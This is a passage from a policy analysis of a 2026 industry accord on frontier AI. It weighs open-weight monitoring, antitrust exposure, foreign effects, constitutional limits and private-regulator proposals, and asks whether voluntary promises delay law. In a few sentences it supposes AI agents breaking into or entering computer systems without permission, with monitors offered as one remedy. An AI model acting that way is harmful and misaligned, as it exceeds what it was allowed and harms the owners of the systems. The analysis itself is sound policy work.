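Open-weight developers face a technical obstacle as well as a financial one. The Accord's first layer includes monitoring a model in use, and a developer can't monitor a model that other people run on their own computers. Meta and Nvidia have published open-weight models, so the signatories know about this difficulty. But both companies have other large sources of income and could give up open releases more easily than a small developer.

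Protect Democracy argues that the testing framework seems to give independent and open-source software developers no way to become trusted partners. If a new model is very good at finding security holes, volunteers who maintain widely used software may get access to it later than the banks and technology companies that depend on their work.

The cost objection is weaker than it looks for the most capable models. A developer's lack of money does not make a dangerous model safer, and a computing threshold such as the one in the model clause already exempts most small companies. A public fund could pay for audits of the few that are not exempt. Solving the monitoring problem requires changing the standard itself, for example by allowing an open-weight developer to show before release that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

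### Competitors who agree on standards

The signatories' standards meetings bring competitors together, and antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually accept joint technical standards, but not when companies use them to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting with people who voted to keep plastic pipes out of a national code. The Supreme Court refused to exempt this conduct from antitrust law. If the signatories wrote a standard that no open-weight model could meet, they could face a similar claim.

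The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Agreeing on a common method for counting a model's break-in attempts would probably cause little trouble. Agreeing to hold back all new models until March would restrict supply, which courts treat much more severely, even if the delay made everyone safer. Yet developers may need such an agreement to slow down, because a company that does so alone may lose customers to the others.

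The president's signature on the Accord does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their joint buying programme. Ropes & Gray note that a 2015 law may protect companies that exchange cybersecurity information, but standards for board committees and auditors are not cybersecurity information.

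Congress has provided a better route in the Defense Production Act. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and the attorney general approves. The procedure also requires official supervision and records of meetings, which would make the standards talks more accountable.

### People outside the United States

American decisions about frontier AI affect people who can't vote in American elections. After the Commerce Department's directive in June, customers worldwide lost access to two Anthropic models. If the Accord's controls fail, the next company an agent breaks into could be in any country.

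The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, in principle, everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. He accepts that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. One alternative he considers is compensating outsiders for harm, which would be more practical here than a vote.

Foreign governments can also pass their own laws, as the European Union has, and developers that want to sell there have to comply. This gives people in large markets some protection. A country of five million people has much less influence, because a frontier developer could stop selling there.

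The testing framework also has a problem abroad. Ropes & Gray warn that a foreign developer may raise security concerns in its own country if it gives its unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency. A foreign company could reasonably refuse, so the framework is unlikely to become an international standard in its present form. The Accord's audits would be easier to share, because the signatories could send auditors' conclusions to safety institutes in other countries, starting with Britain's.

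### Legal limits on contracts and pressure

American courts have limited how the executive branch may use contracts and pressure, and how far private bodies may make public rules.

| Limit | Leading case | Part of the arrangement it could affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right | *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | Contract conditions |
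| Officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech | *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) | Informal pressure on a developer's customers, banks or cloud providers |
| Congress may not let private companies make binding rules for their competitors | *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) | The signatories' standards, if a law made them binding on others |
| Presidents may use their purchasing powers only within the limits of the statute that grants them | Challenges to the vaccine rule for federal contractors (2021–2023) | A safety condition based only on an executive order |

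In the 2013 case, Congress offered money for work against HIV and AIDS only to organisations that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government can define the work it pays for, but can't use the money to control what an organisation says outside that work. A requirement to monitor models and have the monitoring audited mainly regulates conduct, and a company has no constitutional right to leave its models unmonitored. The model clause would therefore probably survive this objection, even though it covers the whole company. The objection would probably defeat a contract that barred the developer from calling for slower AI development.

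The GSA clause's terms on ideology come closer to being illegitimate. An agency can specify how the chatbot it buys should answer, but it would have a much weaker case for also demanding changes to the version the company sells to the public.

In *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York official who supervised insurers had threatened them with enforcement to make them drop the group because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. By the same reasoning, an official may recommend audited models to banks, but may not threaten banks with inspections to make them drop a developer that has criticised the Accord. Most of the commercial pressure in the earlier estimates came from customers who copy the government's condition. That pressure could become unlawful if those customers are not free to decide for themselves.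 The San Francisco court's finding of retaliation against Anthropic shows that judges will look at why officials acted.

The Accord binds only the companies that signed it, so the objection to private delegation does not apply today. It would apply if Congress ordered every developer to follow whatever standards the six adopted. In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners, set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. But the court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that private bodies can help run a public programme if an agency keeps the final decision. The model clause follows this approach, since CAISI publishes the criteria and can overrule an auditor who plays down a fault.

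The fourth limit is probably the most serious for the model clause. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, under a statute that lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. Several appeals courts kept the rule blocked, largely because it went too far beyond purchasing. The Supreme Court never decided the question. A developer could argue that how it monitors an unreleased model has little to do with what an agency bought. The government could reply that an unreliable supplier is a poor choice, but a short statute authorising the condition would be much safer than relying on that argument.

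### Private governance under public supervision

The best case for giving private companies a large role comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while industry self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. Under their proposal, the government sets the results that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that doesn't achieve the required results.

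For example, a government might set a limit on how often AI agents enter systems without permission. One private regulator might meet the limit by requiring better monitors, and another by cutting agents off from the internet. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was better.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that joined and were certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing the models. California's SB 813 follows a similar plan. Ball's version is easier to pass because it benefits companies, but victims of misuse would lose a possible source of compensation.

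Both proposals do better than the Accord on the three tests because elected lawmakers would create the system and a public body could withdraw a licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government would also decide what counts as safe enough. Their plan would cover Clark's own company, but it would bind the company more tightly than the Accord does. The Accord includes only the private part of such a system, since its signatories set their own targets and no public body licenses their auditors.

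The main difficulty is that governments can't easily tell whether private regulators are preventing rare disasters. Suppose companies under one regulator have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and those under another have a 0.1% chance. There is about a 90% chance that neither group has a disaster in ten years. The regulators' records would then look the same, even though one group's risk was ten times the other's, and developers would probably choose the cheaper regulator. Officials would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires some of the expertise the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

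Government recognition can make private assessments more influential without making them more accurate, as happened with credit ratings before 2008. American regulators officially recognised certain rating agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, while the companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

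### Whether promises delay law

The strongest argument against voluntary schemes is that they make laws less likely. A promise can reassure voters, and it gives opponents of a bill a reason to wait and see whether the promise works. Companies also gain time to establish their own practices as the standard, so any later law will probably follow those practices.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested part of this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using survey experiments that told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The experiments measured opinions about environmental policy, not votes on bills, but they make the mechanism plausible.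 They also suggest that the Accord would reassure people more if Microsoft and Amazon had signed it.

What lawmakers have done so far supports the argument only in part.

| Promises | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | President Biden required some reporting of safety tests in October 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Congress passed no frontier AI law. |
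| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in September 2024 but signed SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois also passed laws. |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Senator Mark Warner's bill for mandatory testing had not become law by early December. |
| The Accord, September 2026 | The Senate reportedly stopped an AI bill on the day of the signing. The FRONTIER Act was still before Congress in October. |

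Voluntary commitments did not prevent laws in Europe or in US states. In July 2025, two years after the first White House commitments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban should have had more support if the commitments had convinced senators that no laws were needed.

California's experience gives some support to the weaker claim that promises lead to milder laws. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required independent audits. The later SB 53 builds on the frameworks that developers promised in Seoul and doesn't require such audits. But the promises may have had little to do with the veto, which the governor justified mainly by arguing that SB 1047 singled out large, expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

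Congress has passed no frontier AI law, which fits the delay argument better. But it has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so it might well have done nothing about AI even if developers had promised nothing. The White House has also tried to limit state action. Ropes & Gray report that an executive order in December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws, and that the White House recommended a single national standard in March 2026. These efforts began long before the Accord, so it can't have caused them.

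The bill that was reportedly stopped on 29 September is weak evidence against the Accord. It may or may not have been Warner's bill, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. When a senator asks to pass a bill without a vote, a single objection is enough to stop it, so even a bill with wide support can fail this way. To blame the Accord, critics would need to show that senators who would otherwise have backed the bill cited the companies' promises as a reason to wait.

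The next Congress should provide a better test. Democrats take control in January and have accused the administration of sometimes being too deferential to technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. They can pass a bill requiring audits. If President Trump vetoed it, his reasons would show whether the Accord had become an argument against legislation.
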